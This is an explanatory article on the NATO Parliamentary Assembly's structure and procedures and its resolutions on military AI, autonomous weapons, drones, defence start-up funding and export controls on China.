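# The NATO Parliamentary Assembly and Military AI

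## What is the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, and how does it reach a position?

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly (the Assembly) is a consultative body of legislators from the 32 countries of NATO, the military alliance of North America and Europe. It meets in full twice a year, at a Spring Session and an autumn Annual Session, to debate security and adopt texts. Since 2019, some of those texts have dealt with military uses of artificial intelligence. The latest Annual Session, the 72nd, took place in Berlin in November 2026, and NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte addressed the delegates (NATO, 2026).

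The NATO Parliamentary Assembly was founded by legislators rather than governments. According to NATO, it began in 1955 as an annual conference of parliamentarians who wanted to give substance to the idea that NATO was a political alliance of democracies. It was called the North Atlantic Assembly until 1999. Francken (2024), then leader of Belgium's delegation, noted in *Assemblée parlementaire de l'OTAN* that NATO's founding treaty makes no provision for the Assembly. It has standing only because NATO's governments choose to treat it as a representative body.

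That origin explains why the Assembly has no formal power over NATO. The North Atlantic Council makes NATO's decisions by consensus among governments, and no treaty article gives legislators a vote on the alliance's budget, operations or weapons policy. The Assembly describes its reports and resolutions as non-binding, but the NATO Secretary General replies to the resolutions under an arrangement that grew out of a 1967 Council decision.

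### Members and money

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly has 281 delegates, according to its *Assembly structure* page. It had 269 in May 2021, before Finland and Sweden joined the alliance, and NATO's own page on the Assembly, dated March 2024, still lists 274.

Bigger countries get more seats, but the allocation is far from proportional to population. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) gives the United States 36 seats, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom 18 each, and Canada, Poland and Spain 12 each. Seven countries, including Estonia, Iceland and Slovenia, have three each. Iceland therefore has roughly one delegate for every 120,000 people, while the United States has one for every nine million.

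Each parliament chooses its delegates by its own procedure, but the delegation must reflect the balance of parties in that parliament and cannot include anyone who serves in government. Opposition parties therefore sit in the Assembly. Germany's delegation in 2019 ranged from the right-wing AfD to the left-wing Die Linke. Belgium sends seven full members and seven alternates, drawn from both chambers. Delegates vote as individuals, so one country's delegation can split, and what they say does not commit their government or parliament. Legislators from partner countries bring the total to about 355. They may speak, and many may propose amendments, but they cannot vote.

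A Standing Committee governs the Assembly. Each national delegation has one vote on it, so on most matters Iceland has as much say as the United States. A smaller Bureau, made up of the President, five Vice-Presidents and the Treasurer, runs the Assembly between the committee's meetings. The permanent staff, the International Secretariat in Brussels, handle administration and do most of the research. A legislator signs and defends each report, but officials have done much of the work behind it.

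The Assembly has a small budget. Francken put it at €4,860,923 for 2025, of which €4,797,713 came from national contributions. Belgium's share was €98,099, split equally between its two chambers. According to the Assembly's *Budget & Finance* page, parliaments or governments contribute under the formula for NATO's civil budget, and the money covers the secretariat's running costs. National delegations pay for their own participation. Under the formula for 2021 to 2024, the United States and Germany each contributed about 16 per cent, although Germany has half as many seats, according to *NATO's direct funding arrangements*, an analysis by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Assembly also receives a NATO subsidy, so Francken's description of it as financially independent of NATO is slightly too strong, but the 2025 figures leave only about €63,000 for all sources other than national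 contributions.

### The five committees

Most of the work happens in five committees: Political, Defence and Security, Economics and Security, Science and Technology, and Democracy and Security. Between them they have eight sub-committees. The Science and Technology Committee is one of the smaller ones, with 40 fixed seats in the 2021 rules against 58 on the Political Committee. (Delegations with three or four members may sit on all five committees but vote in only three or four of them, so the number of voters varies a little.)

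Military AI is mainly the responsibility of the Science and Technology Committee, which studies what a technology can do and how it would affect armed forces. Its October 2019 agenda in London was typical. The German delegation's minutes, published by the Bundestag as *65. Jahrestagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2020), list a briefing on NATO's research priorities, a report on AI in the armed forces, and two discussions of submarine hunting and maritime research.

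The Economics and Security Committee examines the same technologies in terms of markets, trade and regulation. In London it debated a report on digital markets, and the discussion quickly turned to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Five years later in Montréal it considered a report on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. The Australian Parliament's *Report of the Parliamentary Delegation to Canada and the 70th Annual Session* (2025), by two observers who attended, summarises the dual-use report as a call for ambitious public policy to keep the Allies' technological edge.

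The Committee on Democracy and Security, known until recently as the Committee on the Civil Dimension of Security, considers how technology affects citizens and elections, above all through disinformation. Technology is a smaller part of this committee's work. Its reports in Montréal were on sexual violence in conflict and the destruction of cultural heritage.

### From topic to vote

A report takes about a year. Committees propose subjects and the Standing Committee approves them, partly to stop two committees from writing the same report. The Standing Committee can also cap the number of reports. At the Annual Session, each committee elects a General Rapporteur, the legislator who will draft its main report for the coming year. It also elects rapporteurs for its sub-committees and may add Special Rapporteurs for particular subjects. No rapporteur may hold the same post for more than three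 years in a row.

Over the following months, sub-committees travel on fact-finding visits, always with a member of the secretariat, and committees hear from outside experts. One of these experts was NATO's chief scientist, Bryan Wells, who briefed the Science and Technology Committee in London immediately before it debated AI. A delegate asked him how much weight his organisation gave to the technology.

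Delegations should receive the rapporteur's draft at least four weeks before the Spring Session. The rapporteur presents it there, and members comment on it but don't take a final vote. Before autumn the rapporteur has to take account of these comments, but may do so "in whatever form they deem appropriate".

Delegates propose formal amendments at the Annual Session. In committee, an amendment needs the backing of three delegates from three countries, or of one head of delegation acting for the whole delegation. The committee votes on amendments first and then on the text. If two amendments to the same paragraph are incompatible, the committee votes first on the one that departs further from the draft. Many changes are uncontested. In 2024 the Belgian senator Viviane Teitelbaum tabled seven amendments to a resolution on sexual violence in conflict, and Francken recorded that all seven were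 adopted unanimously.

The committee decides by a simple majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. It can adopt a report, reject it or take note of it, and the Assembly publishes only adopted reports. Reports go no further than the committee, but resolutions go on to the full Assembly. Amendments there need the support of five delegates from three countries or of a head of delegation, and a tied vote means rejection. The Montréal session produced 16 reports and five resolutions, including one on the responsible military use of AI.

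A member presents a declaration directly to the full Assembly, at the President's request and with the Standing Committee's approval, without a vote in a subject committee. This shorter process suits the Spring Session, when a NATO summit is often only weeks away. In May 2024 the heads of delegation reviewed two draft declarations in the Standing Committee and voted on the amendments. At the Spring Session in Vilnius in June 2026, a Vice-President, Sir Alec Shelbrooke, presented the declaration, according to the Armenian news report *NATO PA adopts declaration in favor of a stronger and more stable* (1lurer.am, 2026).

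| Text | Who adopts it | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Committee report | One committee, at the Annual Session | No fixed addressee |
| Resolution | A committee, then the full Assembly | Governments or parliaments, mostly those of the Allies; sometimes international organisations |
| Declaration | The full Assembly, with no committee vote | No fixed addressee; in spring, often the leaders about to meet at a NATO summit |
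| Recommendation | A committee, then the full Assembly | The North Atlantic Council, which should reply |

The last row is confusing because the Assembly also calls its resolutions "policy recommendations". The difference in weight between a report and a resolution is easier to overlook and matters more. Only a few dozen people may have voted on a twenty-page report, while the whole Assembly has voted on the accompanying resolution, which may be two pages long.

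### A report that failed

Drafts are sometimes rejected. In London in October 2019, Christian Tybring-Gjedde of Norway, General Rapporteur of the Economics and Security Committee, presented a report and a draft resolution on economic sanctions. He had studied the sanctions on Iran, North Korea and Russia. He argued that sanctions work less well when the target can evade them, when they hurt it too little, when they cost the country imposing them too much, or when they lack broad international support. He also argued that they sometimes backfire and entrench the regime they are meant to weaken. He wanted governments to use sanctions sparingly, tie them to clear political aims, and specify what a target must do to have them lifted. He also wanted limits on secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties for doing business with the target.

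Gerald Connolly, an American delegate, said he was shocked by the conclusion. He considered sanctions a proven instrument and thought the text would undermine the approach the Allies had shared until then. Delegates from other countries also objected. Tybring-Gjedde replied that he was surprised, because nobody had objected when he presented the draft in Bratislava in the spring. The committee then rejected the report by 16 votes to 15. Tybring-Gjedde did not put the resolution to a vote, saying that a resolution needed a strong consensus to pass in the Assembly. He promised to revise the text.

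The report would have been saved if one delegate had changed sides. The written rules require only a majority, which is a lower bar than the one Tybring-Gjedde described. His account calls for some caution because he had just lost a vote and had every reason to avoid losing another, but the other results in the Bundestag minutes fit it. The same committee adopted its reports on North Macedonia and on digital markets unanimously and without changes, and the Science and Technology Committee was unanimous on AI.

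If rapporteurs expect to need near-consensus, they will soften or remove sentences that a large delegation might oppose before the text comes up in autumn. This is an inference from one failure and several texts that passed easily, but it affects how to read everything the Assembly has adopted on AI. The wording of an adopted text probably reflects what most delegates already agreed on. If a resolution does not call for a ban on some weapon, that is only weak evidence that no delegate wanted one. As Tybring-Gjedde found out, delegates who stay silent in spring do not necessarily agree with the text.

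### The vocabulary of military AI

"Emerging and disruptive technologies" is NATO's term for new technologies that it expects to change defence, including AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons. "Emerging" means that the technology is still maturing, and "disruptive" means that it could upset the existing balance between armed forces. The term is a planning category with no legal force. The technologies have little in common technically, but NATO groups them because they pose a similar problem for defence ministries. Civilian companies develop many of them, often faster than armies can buy them.

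The most important distinction within military AI is between decision-support systems and lethal autonomous weapons. A decision-support system might search hours of drone footage, pick out what look like artillery pieces and rank them as targets, after which a person decides whether to fire. A lethal autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack a target without further human action. Governments have not agreed on a legal definition of these weapons. An uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily autonomous, since a pilot may be flying it from the ground. Matej Tonin of Slovenia, who wrote the Assembly's 2019 report on AI, made a similar distinction between decision support and autonomous robots. The distinction can be less clear in practice. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target is formally making a decision, but may have no way of checking the software's proposal.

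The phrase "meaningful human control" stands for the idea that a person must understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to answer for its use of force. On this view, a commander has to know roughly how the weapon will behave where it is sent and be able to limit or stop it, not just press a button. People who use the phrase disagree about how much understanding is enough, and about whether control has to come at the moment of firing or can come earlier, in the design or the orders. This vagueness helps make the phrase acceptable. Tonin told his committee in London that internationally agreed rules were a long way off, and that human control over AI and autonomous weapons was probably the only point on which the whole world could agree.

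## What has it said about military AI and autonomous weapons?

The Science and Technology Committee adopted Matej Tonin's *Report on Artificial Intelligence* in October 2019, and the Assembly returned five years later to most of the problems he had identified. Tonin (2019) wrote that almost all defence experts thought AI could affect every domain and level of warfare. He concentrated on decision-support software and on robots that act with some autonomy. He told the committee that AI would speed up analysis and that countries would have to reorganise their armed forces and rethink how they planned to fight.

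Tonin concluded that the Allies that lead in defence innovation must keep their lead by investing in research and development. He also concluded that the gap in AI between Allies must stay small enough for their forces to work together, which is known as "interoperability". If one army's software can turn drone footage into a list of targets in seconds, but the army next to it passes reports by radio and cannot read the list, the faster army must either wait or go ahead alone.

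These conclusions are in tension. If the leaders invest more, the gap grows unless the other Allies do too, and many of them have small budgets. Tonin's test of a tolerable gap was also imprecise, since nobody can say in advance how wide a gap interoperability will bridge. He named money as one obstacle, along with the slow uptake of new applications and difficulty recruiting and keeping AI experts.

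### The 2019 debates on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons came up twice at the Spring Session in Bratislava, according to the minutes in the Bundestag's *Frühjahrstagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2020). Agnes Vadai of Hungary told Pavel Zuna, who ran the office that coordinates NATO's joint research, that she had ethical concerns about the development of killer robots. Zuna said NATO was still discussing the question. He suggested that one possible condition was that a person steering the robot would have to be in its immediate vicinity.

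That would be a strange rule, because a drone pilot a thousand kilometres away can have full control of a weapon, while a soldier next to a machine that picks its own targets may have almost none. But Zuna was thinking aloud, and his answer mainly shows how unsettled the matter was inside NATO in 2019.

Tonin then presented his draft. He said that weapons operating without human control did not yet exist. The international community agreed that people must keep control of them, he said, but was still negotiating what control meant and how to put it into law. Sven Koopmans of the Netherlands said that autonomous killer weapons already existed, and that both states and non-state groups had them and were developing more. He asked whether the world needed new rules, international agreements or bans. Tonin doubted that such weapons existed but called human control indispensable.

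The two men may have been using different definitions. Some naval guns, once switched on, detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and some munitions circle over an area until they find a radar to hit. These count as autonomous weapons if the term covers any machine that picks its own targets, but not if it is reserved for machines that roam a battlefield and choose among people. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a separate body belonging to a human rights organisation, had a similar problem with definitions. Its *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's broad definition, which covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, yet places their emergence in the near future.

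If Tonin was right, governments had time to agree on rules before anyone fielded the weapons. But if Koopmans was right, a ban would require states to give up weapons they already owned, and it would not bind armed groups that sign no treaties.

In London that October, the discussion moved from whether the weapons existed to whether law could keep up with them. According to the Bundestag minutes, Fabrizio Ortis of Italy asked whether laws were needed before AI was developed. Tonin replied that development was already under way and that there was no higher authority to decide the matter. He described international rules as remote, a more pessimistic view than he had given in Bratislava, where he spoke of a negotiation in progress.

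Jean-Christophe Lagarde of France went further. He worried that China, Russia and private individuals would all ignore ethics when they developed AI, and asked whether there was any point in discussing universal rules based on ethics. The minutes record no reply. The committee adopted the report unanimously. Members who wanted law first and members who doubted that law would work could easily vote for the same text because neither of Tonin's two conclusions concerned law.

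### Resolution 472 and the search for norms

The full NATO Parliamentary Assembly addressed the regulation of new military technology in Lisbon on 11 October 2021, in Resolution 472, *Reviving Arms Control in a Dynamic Strategic Environment*. Most of the resolution concerns nuclear weapons, space and biological threats. In one of its thirteen requests, the Assembly urged governments "to jointly explore preliminary rules-of-the-road, standards, and norms" for the worldwide deployment of emerging and disruptive technologies in military systems. A footnote lists seven of these technologies, including AI and autonomy.

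This request is cautious because the Assembly asked governments only to explore preliminary norms, which they could do by holding a meeting. The stated purpose was to preserve strategic stability, a condition in which no major power is tempted to strike first. The request does not mention human control or autonomous weapons. In the same resolution, the Assembly also asked for more research money for the same seven technologies.

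The Assembly also asked governments to work out how new technologies could help verify that states were keeping their arms control agreements. It did not say how this would work for autonomous weapons. Agreements on these would be hard to verify because a drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire and one that doesn't may be identical apart from their software.

### NATO's six principles

NATO governments published their own rules almost immediately. NATO released its first AI strategy on 22 October 2021, eleven days after the vote in Lisbon, which is too soon for the strategy to have been a response. In the opening paragraphs, NATO described AI as an unprecedented opportunity to strengthen its technological edge, and warned that AI would also increase the speed of the threats it faced. The core of the strategy is six Principles of Responsible Use, which Allies undertook to follow when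 they develop and use AI in defence:

- Lawfulness: AI must comply with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must use judgment and care, and a human must be answerable for what the system does.
- Explainability and traceability: the people who use or review a system must be able to understand it well enough and trace how it was built.
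- Reliability: each system needs a defined purpose, and its makers or users must test it for that purpose throughout its life.
- Governability: people must be able to notice unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take steps to reduce unintended bias in software and data.

When an officer approves targets that software has proposed, the principles require someone to be responsible for the strike and the software to be tested for that kind of task. The officer should also have some way to understand the proposal and to stop the system. But the principles do not set a minimum time for checking each target or specify whether the software may ever fire without approval, so an Ally could field a lethal autonomous weapon and argue that it complied with all six.

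NATO took a similar approach in a separate text on autonomous systems. Allies agreed that the use of these systems must be based on Allied norms, values and international law. They also hoped to reach a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems, which they evidently did not yet have.

Governments revised NATO's AI strategy in July 2024, mainly because of generative AI, which produces text and images. They warned that the technology could generate dangerous disinformation but considered it vital for NATO to adopt it as soon as possible, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). NATO also said it needed to know more about which testers, safety bodies and certification services existed and how mature they were. It wanted access to specialised laboratories and planned to recommend a baseline of good practice for testing and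 certifying AI. NATO had started work on a certification standard in February 2023, so it was still looking for qualified testers nearly a year and a half later. This is a serious gap because the principle of reliability depends on testing.

### What Resolution 495 asks for

The Assembly gave its view of the revised strategy in Montréal four months later. Vadai, who had raised killer robots in Bratislava, now chaired the Science and Technology Committee. The rapporteur was Sven Clement of Luxembourg, elected a vice-chair of the sub-committee on technology trends, under Tonin, in 2019. According to the minutes in the Bundestag's *70. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2025), Clement described how armed forces use AI and the problems they face with procurement, technology, interoperability, law and ethics. He said the goal was a universal standard for military AI.

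The minutes record two questions. Stuart Anderson of the United Kingdom asked how legislation and governments could keep pace. Clement said the responsible bodies had to follow developments continuously, an answer that does not cover what they should do when they fall behind. Ales Rezar of Slovenia asked about disinformation. The minutes do not show anyone raising autonomous weapons. The committee adopted the report unanimously.

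Members proposed three amendments to the accompanying resolution, and the Science and Technology Committee accepted all of them after adjusting the wording. The minutes don't record what the amendments were or who proposed them. The committee approved Clement's text unanimously, and the full Assembly adopted it on 25 November 2024 as Resolution 495.

The resolution contains ten requests to Allied governments and parliaments, several of which are about using more AI. The Assembly wants Allies to work together on civilian and military AI, agree on common operational and tactical standards, and build an "ecosystem" through which armed forces can adopt commercial products after assessing the risks. It identifies mismatched data, disputes over who controls data, and systems that do not connect as obstacles to interoperability.

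In one request, which takes up Tonin's second conclusion, the Assembly asked governments to ensure that every Ally reaches a minimum level of AI adoption and to consider how smaller countries could contribute to standards and integration. This improves on Tonin's wording because one can check whether a country has reached a minimum, although the Assembly did not say what the minimum is.

Other requests concern restraint and public trust. Governments should explain the role of AI in the armed forces to the public, involve regulators and civilians when armies adopt civilian technology, and prioritise funding for start-ups that follow NATO's ethical and legal principles. They should balance military needs against political priorities and build on existing approaches to regulating military AI. They should also keep NATO's main AI documents in line with the European Union's, above all on ethics.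 In Bratislava in 2019, Clement had argued for closer cooperation between the two organisations on cyber defence.

The tenth request comes closest to calling for international law. In it, the Assembly asks governments to keep strongly supporting comprehensive and universal norms and standards for the ethical, lawful and responsible use of military AI. Norms and standards can be voluntary, so a government could meet this request and still oppose a treaty.

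### A convention that nobody is asked to negotiate

In the third paragraph of the resolution's preamble, the Assembly affirmed the need to adopt an international convention regulating the use of AI in lethal autonomous weapons. The preamble gives the reasons for the resolution, and the requests come after it. None of the ten requests mentions a convention, so the Assembly did not ask any government to negotiate one.

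The German text has *in Bekräftigung*, which can mean "affirming" or "reaffirming". If it means "reaffirming", the Assembly must already have called for a convention in another text, because neither Resolution 472 nor Tonin's two conclusions of 2019 includes such a call. The closest precedent in those debates is Tonin's insistence on human control, which a person can favour without wanting a treaty.

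The proposed convention is also vaguer than what other international bodies have wanted. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, has also pressed for regulation. IPU (2024) described calls by the United Nations and others for a binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in line with the law of armed conflict. The Assembly set no date and spoke of regulating AI in these weapons, without saying whether any should be illegal. Its wording would allow a treaty that permitted most of them under certain conditions.

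The minutes do not show why the convention stayed in the preamble, though the content of the three amendments might. Perhaps some delegates could accept it as a principle but not as a demand on their own government, which would fit the Assembly's habit of looking for near-consensus on resolutions. Or Clement may have thought that common standards were achievable sooner.

The Assembly also affirmed that people must retain control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which it described as a core part of NATO's deterrence and defence, but it made no request about this either. The principle covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software could still help detect an incoming missile or estimate where it will land, and a leader with a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on its output. The resolution does not address how much AI those warning systems may contain.

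### Would rivals obey the rules?

Lagarde's doubts from 2019 reappear in the preamble to Resolution 495. The Assembly warned that China and Russia were increasingly active in military AI and worked under fewer democratic and ethical constraints than the Allies. It thought they might not respect international initiatives on responsible use. As evidence, it cited the 2024 Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul, where China took part but did not endorse the resulting plan of action.

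China's refusal to endorse a voluntary plan shows only that it did not want to make that commitment, so it is weak evidence that China would break a treaty it had signed. Resolution 472 contains better evidence for Lagarde's side. In it, the Assembly deplored Russia's failure to comply with four arms control agreements, including those on chemical weapons and intermediate-range missiles, and complained that China refused to join arms control talks.

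In 2021 the Assembly still saw value in arms control. It asked governments to keep pressing Russia to honour its obligations and to engage Chinese leaders directly by identifying shared benefits. It also held that arms control and deterrence had to go together. By the same reasoning, the risk of cheating is a reason to negotiate a convention carefully and stay armed, not to give up on one.

Lagarde made a prediction about rivals and doubted whether common rules were worth discussing, but one can share the prediction and still want rules. A convention would bind the Allies' own forces and give their soldiers and courts a common standard, whatever Russia did. Koopmans's point about non-state groups gives governments another reason to act, because states could agree not to supply those groups. The strongest objection is that weapons that wait for human approval may lose to faster ones that don't,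 so an army that keeps its promise could be beaten by one that breaks it. How often that would happen depends on the weapon and the setting. It is easier to imagine in missile defence, where seconds count, than in an attack on a building that someone has watched for days. The legislators did not draw such distinctions in the debates of 2019 and 2024, although a workable treaty would probably need them.

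### Did the Assembly test NATO's principles?

In Resolution 495 the Assembly mostly endorsed what NATO was doing. It welcomed the revised strategy and reaffirmed the six principles. It also strongly supported the work of several NATO bodies, including the Data and AI Review Board, which governments set up to help put the principles into practice.

The Assembly did include some criticism in the preamble, observing that military demand for rapid adoption makes civilian oversight and regulation difficult, and that most national and international attempts to regulate AI do not apply to defence. This led to its most pointed request on the subject, that governments ensure ethical and legal guidelines are effectively implemented.

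Real scrutiny would be more specific. Legislators could choose one system that an Ally uses to find targets and ask who reviewed it, for what purpose, on what data, and whether any review had ever stopped a purchase. The resolution sets no deadline for the certification standard NATO had been working on since February 2023, and it does not ask the review board to publish its findings. The Assembly could also have asked NATO for documents, though it cannot compel NATO to hand them over.

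NATO researchers have continued to study what human control means in practice, the question Tonin left open. In January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study of meaningful human control in military AI, with methods for keeping appropriate oversight as systems become more autonomous, according to GovConExec, an American trade publication.

Resolution 495 gives the Assembly's position as of November 2024, and delegates have had several opportunities to change it since. At the 2025 Annual Session in Ljubljana, the Science and Technology Committee adopted a report on uncrewed systems, and the full Assembly adopted Resolution 503 on uncrewed warfare. The calendar on the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *70th Annual Session* page lists 2026 sessions in Vilnius from 29 May to 1 June and in Berlin from 20 to 23 November. A request to negotiate a convention, rather than just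 a mention in the preamble, would be the clearest sign that the Assembly's position had changed.

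## What has it asked for on drones, start-up funding, China and disinformation?

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly had previously supported a convention on autonomous weapons, but its Resolution 503, on uncrewed warfare, does not mention one. The resolution, published in *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025), also does not mention human control or even AI. The word "autonomy" appears once, in a description of what NATO's start-up programme planned to work on in 2026.

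Drones are not necessarily autonomous weapons, but the war in Ukraine is pushing them in that direction. Pilots usually steer drones by radio, so the other side jams the signal. One response is software that keeps the drone on its target after the link fails, and the next step is software that also finds the target. In Resolution 503 the Assembly asked Allies to prepare for quick cycles of "measures, counter-measures and counter-counter-measures", but it did not consider that such a cycle may lead to drones that operate without a pilot.

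### Drones and the lessons of Ukraine

Sven Clement drafted both the resolution and the report behind it. He was only acting rapporteur, since the sub-committee on technology trends had re-elected Joe Weingarten of Germany, who wrote its 2023 report on robotics and autonomous systems. Clement told the committee that Russia's war against Ukraine showed the subject's importance, and that he had also drawn on conflicts in Africa and South Asia. According to the minutes in the Bundestag's *71. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2026), he also discussed how crewed and uncrewed systems work together, and ended with recommendations on interoperability, adaptability, ethical standards and industrial cooperation.

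The committee adopted the report and the draft resolution unanimously. The American delegation could not travel to Ljubljana because of the US government shutdown, although the minutes list an amendment on industrial cooperation from Mike Turner, an American delegate.

The main military problem in the resolution is the cost of defending against drones. The Assembly described drone attacks as a possible "financial and industrial denial-of-service attack", after the computing term for flooding a website with requests until it stops working. It gave no prices, but suppose an attacker sends 100 drones that cost €30,000 each, and the defender fires one €1 million missile at each. Even if every missile hits, the defender has spent €100 million and the attacker €3 million.

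The defender may still be right to fire, because a drone that reaches a power station can easily do more than €1 million of damage. Doing the same the next night is harder, because missiles take time to build and a defender who runs out of them is helpless whatever its budget. The attack therefore strains the defender's industry as well as its finances. James Henry Bergeron, political adviser to the commander of NATO's maritime forces, told the committee in Ljubljana that Russia's use of drone swarms and AI-supported systems was adding to the pressure to innovate, and that NATO needed cheaper countermeasures, some of them using AI.

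Not all of the Assembly's other requests on air defence fit this analysis. In Resolution 499, which the Defence and Security Committee drafted, it told Allies to commit to "at least a five-fold increase in air and missile defence systems". If most of the new systems fire expensive missiles, Allies will have more missiles but will spend more on shooting down each cheap drone than the drone cost. Some of the increase is necessary anyway, because Russia also fires ballistic missiles, and cheap interceptors are little use against those. The resolution doesn't specify how much of the money should go to each threat.

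A few weeks after Russian incursions into the airspace of Poland, Lithuania and Estonia, the Assembly voted to back plans by the European Union and individual Allies for a "drone wall", a belt of sensors and defences along NATO's eastern border. It said the builders should draw on Ukrainian expertise. Latvia's delegates had pressed for a drone wall, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima delegation to NATO Parliamentary Assembly emphasizes need for creation of drone wall* (2025). The Assembly also wanted governments to revise NATO's rules of engagement, which set out when forces may open fire, to deal with drones.

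The Science and Technology Committee returned to the cost problem in 2026. Žan Mahnič of Slovenia was to write a report on directed-energy weapons, which fire lasers or microwaves and so use electricity for each shot instead of a missile. According to the abstract in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's programme for the year, which is blunter than Resolution 503, the cost asymmetry makes the Allies' current responses "unsustainable in the long run". Mahnič planned to focus on advice for Allies that are not developing such weapons. In its 2024 resolution on air and missile defence, the Assembly had already encouraged Allies to adopt directed-energy weapons early.

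The Assembly also saw Ukraine as a model for buying weapons. In most armies, a unit that needs a new drone reports the need, a ministry turns it into a specification, companies bid, and the drone arrives years later. Ukraine set up an online marketplace for military technology where soldiers order what they need directly. The Assembly applauded this for moving control over procurement down to the units that do the fighting.

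The Assembly asked that soldiers be able to deal directly with the developers and producers of uncrewed systems, but it did not ask Allies to copy the marketplace. It also wanted Allies to be able to increase production quickly, in part by placing 3D printers close to the front. Direct contact without a marketplace is a sensible compromise, because a marketplace works best when units are in combat and learn within days whether a purchase works well. An army at peace gets that feedback only from exercises, and units that each buy their own equipment may end up with drones that cannot share data.

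Other requests address that second danger. The Assembly asked Allies to develop and enforce common standards for connecting uncrewed systems to older equipment, and to include uncrewed systems in all Allied exercises. National purchases should be consistent with NATO's defence planning process, through which the alliance works out which forces each Ally should provide. In peacetime, the systems also have to be compatible with civilian air traffic. The Assembly insisted throughout that drones complement crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles rather than replace them.

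The Assembly warned in the preamble that the rush to deploy uncrewed systems must not lead armies to overlook international law or binding rules of engagement. It asked governments to keep the ethical and legal challenges in mind, including civilian oversight, and to make sure that guidelines are "effectively implemented on the ground", which repeats a request from Resolution 495 almost word for word. This time delegates were dealing with a specific class of weapons, and could have asked, for example, who must approve a strike when a drone has lost contact with its pilot.

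### Money for start-ups

The Assembly was worried about defence innovation before NATO had its present programmes. In September 2020 Leona Alleslev of Canada presented a draft report to 38 parliamentarians at an online meeting. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation* (2020), she warned that NATO's technological edge was eroding rapidly, but said NATO countries were still second to none in many fields of research. She concluded that they were in a race to adopt technology more than to invent it. Among other things, she wanted NATO countries to explore "seed money" for demonstrations and quick studies.

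NATO later created two bodies that do something like this. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) sets problems, picks start-ups that propose solutions, and gives them grants, advice and access to test sites. The NATO Innovation Fund has €1 billion from participating Allies, which it invests in young companies in return for shares. DIANA helps companies show that their products work and the fund helps them grow, but neither buys drones for an army.

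The Assembly has praised both DIANA and the fund. Baldwin (2024), in *Critical Dual-Use Technologies*, took them as proof that NATO considers innovation fundamental to security and wants to supplement national programmes with collective ones. In 2024 the Assembly applauded DIANA's launch and build-up, and in Resolution 503 it strongly supported the fund's investments in companies that make uncrewed aircraft and boats. But this praise is for effort, and none of these passages names a product that started in DIANA and ended up in an Allied army, which is the result that matters. In a May 2025 declaration, the Assembly urged leaders to "deliver on" NATO's innovation initiatives, which suggests that delegates did not think leaders had done so yet.

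The fund is also small. In Resolution 499 the Assembly noted that Canada and the European Allies had increased defence spending by $187 billion over two years. The fund is well under one per cent of that increase, so start-ups' prospects will depend far more on how defence ministries spend their ordinary budgets.

In Ljubljana, Clement raised procurement barriers and gaps in start-up funding with NATO's chief scientist, Steen Søndergaard. According to the Bundestag minutes, Søndergaard replied that governments should take more risks, buy faster and use more flexible funding. The Canadian delegate Cheryl Gallant asked how his organisation worked with DIANA, and he said it gave DIANA technical support, but nobody seems to have asked him how many of DIANA's companies had won a contract.

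His advice is sound but especially hard for legislators to follow. A ministry that takes more risks will sometimes pay for drones that don't work, and members of parliament are usually the ones who complain about the waste. When Stuart Anderson of the United Kingdom asked Bergeron what parliaments could do for innovation, Bergeron agreed that existing structures were often too slow and said the culture needed to change.

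At the same session, Rob Murray presented a more ambitious proposal to the Economics and Security Committee: a Defence, Security and Resilience Bank, which would use government backing to attract private capital for defence companies, above all small and medium-sized ones. He said four or five countries could found it, though others would have to join quickly. Lord Fox of the United Kingdom doubted that it was politically feasible when national budgets were so tight. Denise Kingsmill, also from the United Kingdom, asked how the bank would avoid distorting markets and wasting money, and Murray pointed to clear governance, transparent criteria and parliamentary control.

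Clement's planned report for 2026, on the "valley of death", comes closest to criticising the whole system. The term refers to the period after a company has built a prototype and before it has a long-term government contract. By then a start-up has spent its development money, but it still has to pay its engineers while a ministry decides. According to the abstract in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's programme, a lack of agile funding makes it harder to turn larger defence budgets into better forces. Alleslev's seed money would not solve this, since it pays for the prototype. More grants at the start could even make things worse, because more companies would reach this stage without any increase in the number of long-term contracts.

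### China, chips and export controls

The Assembly's work on technology discusses China mainly in the context of trade. Harriett Baldwin of the United Kingdom, General Rapporteur of the Economics and Security Committee in 2024, began by observing that armed forces increasingly adopt technology that companies have developed for civilian customers. In the past, defence companies invented things that later found civilian uses. Adopting civilian technology saves armed forces money because the private sector pays much of the initial development cost and large commercial sales lower the price of each unit.

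The drawback is that rivals can also buy products on the open market. Baldwin wrote that China was using espionage, theft of intellectual property and huge investment programmes to keep pace with the West, while Russia was evading export controls on a large scale with Chinese help. She thought that China faced considerable barriers and that the West could still compete. She wanted tighter export controls, more money for enforcing sanctions, better counter-espionage and, in some cases, secondary sanctions.

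In 2019 this committee narrowly rejected Christian Tybring-Gjedde's report, which called for limits on secondary sanctions. Five years later it adopted Baldwin's report with two abstentions and, after voting on 15 amendments, unanimously approved a resolution asking governments to enforce secondary sanctions on military technology. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is the obvious explanation for the change.

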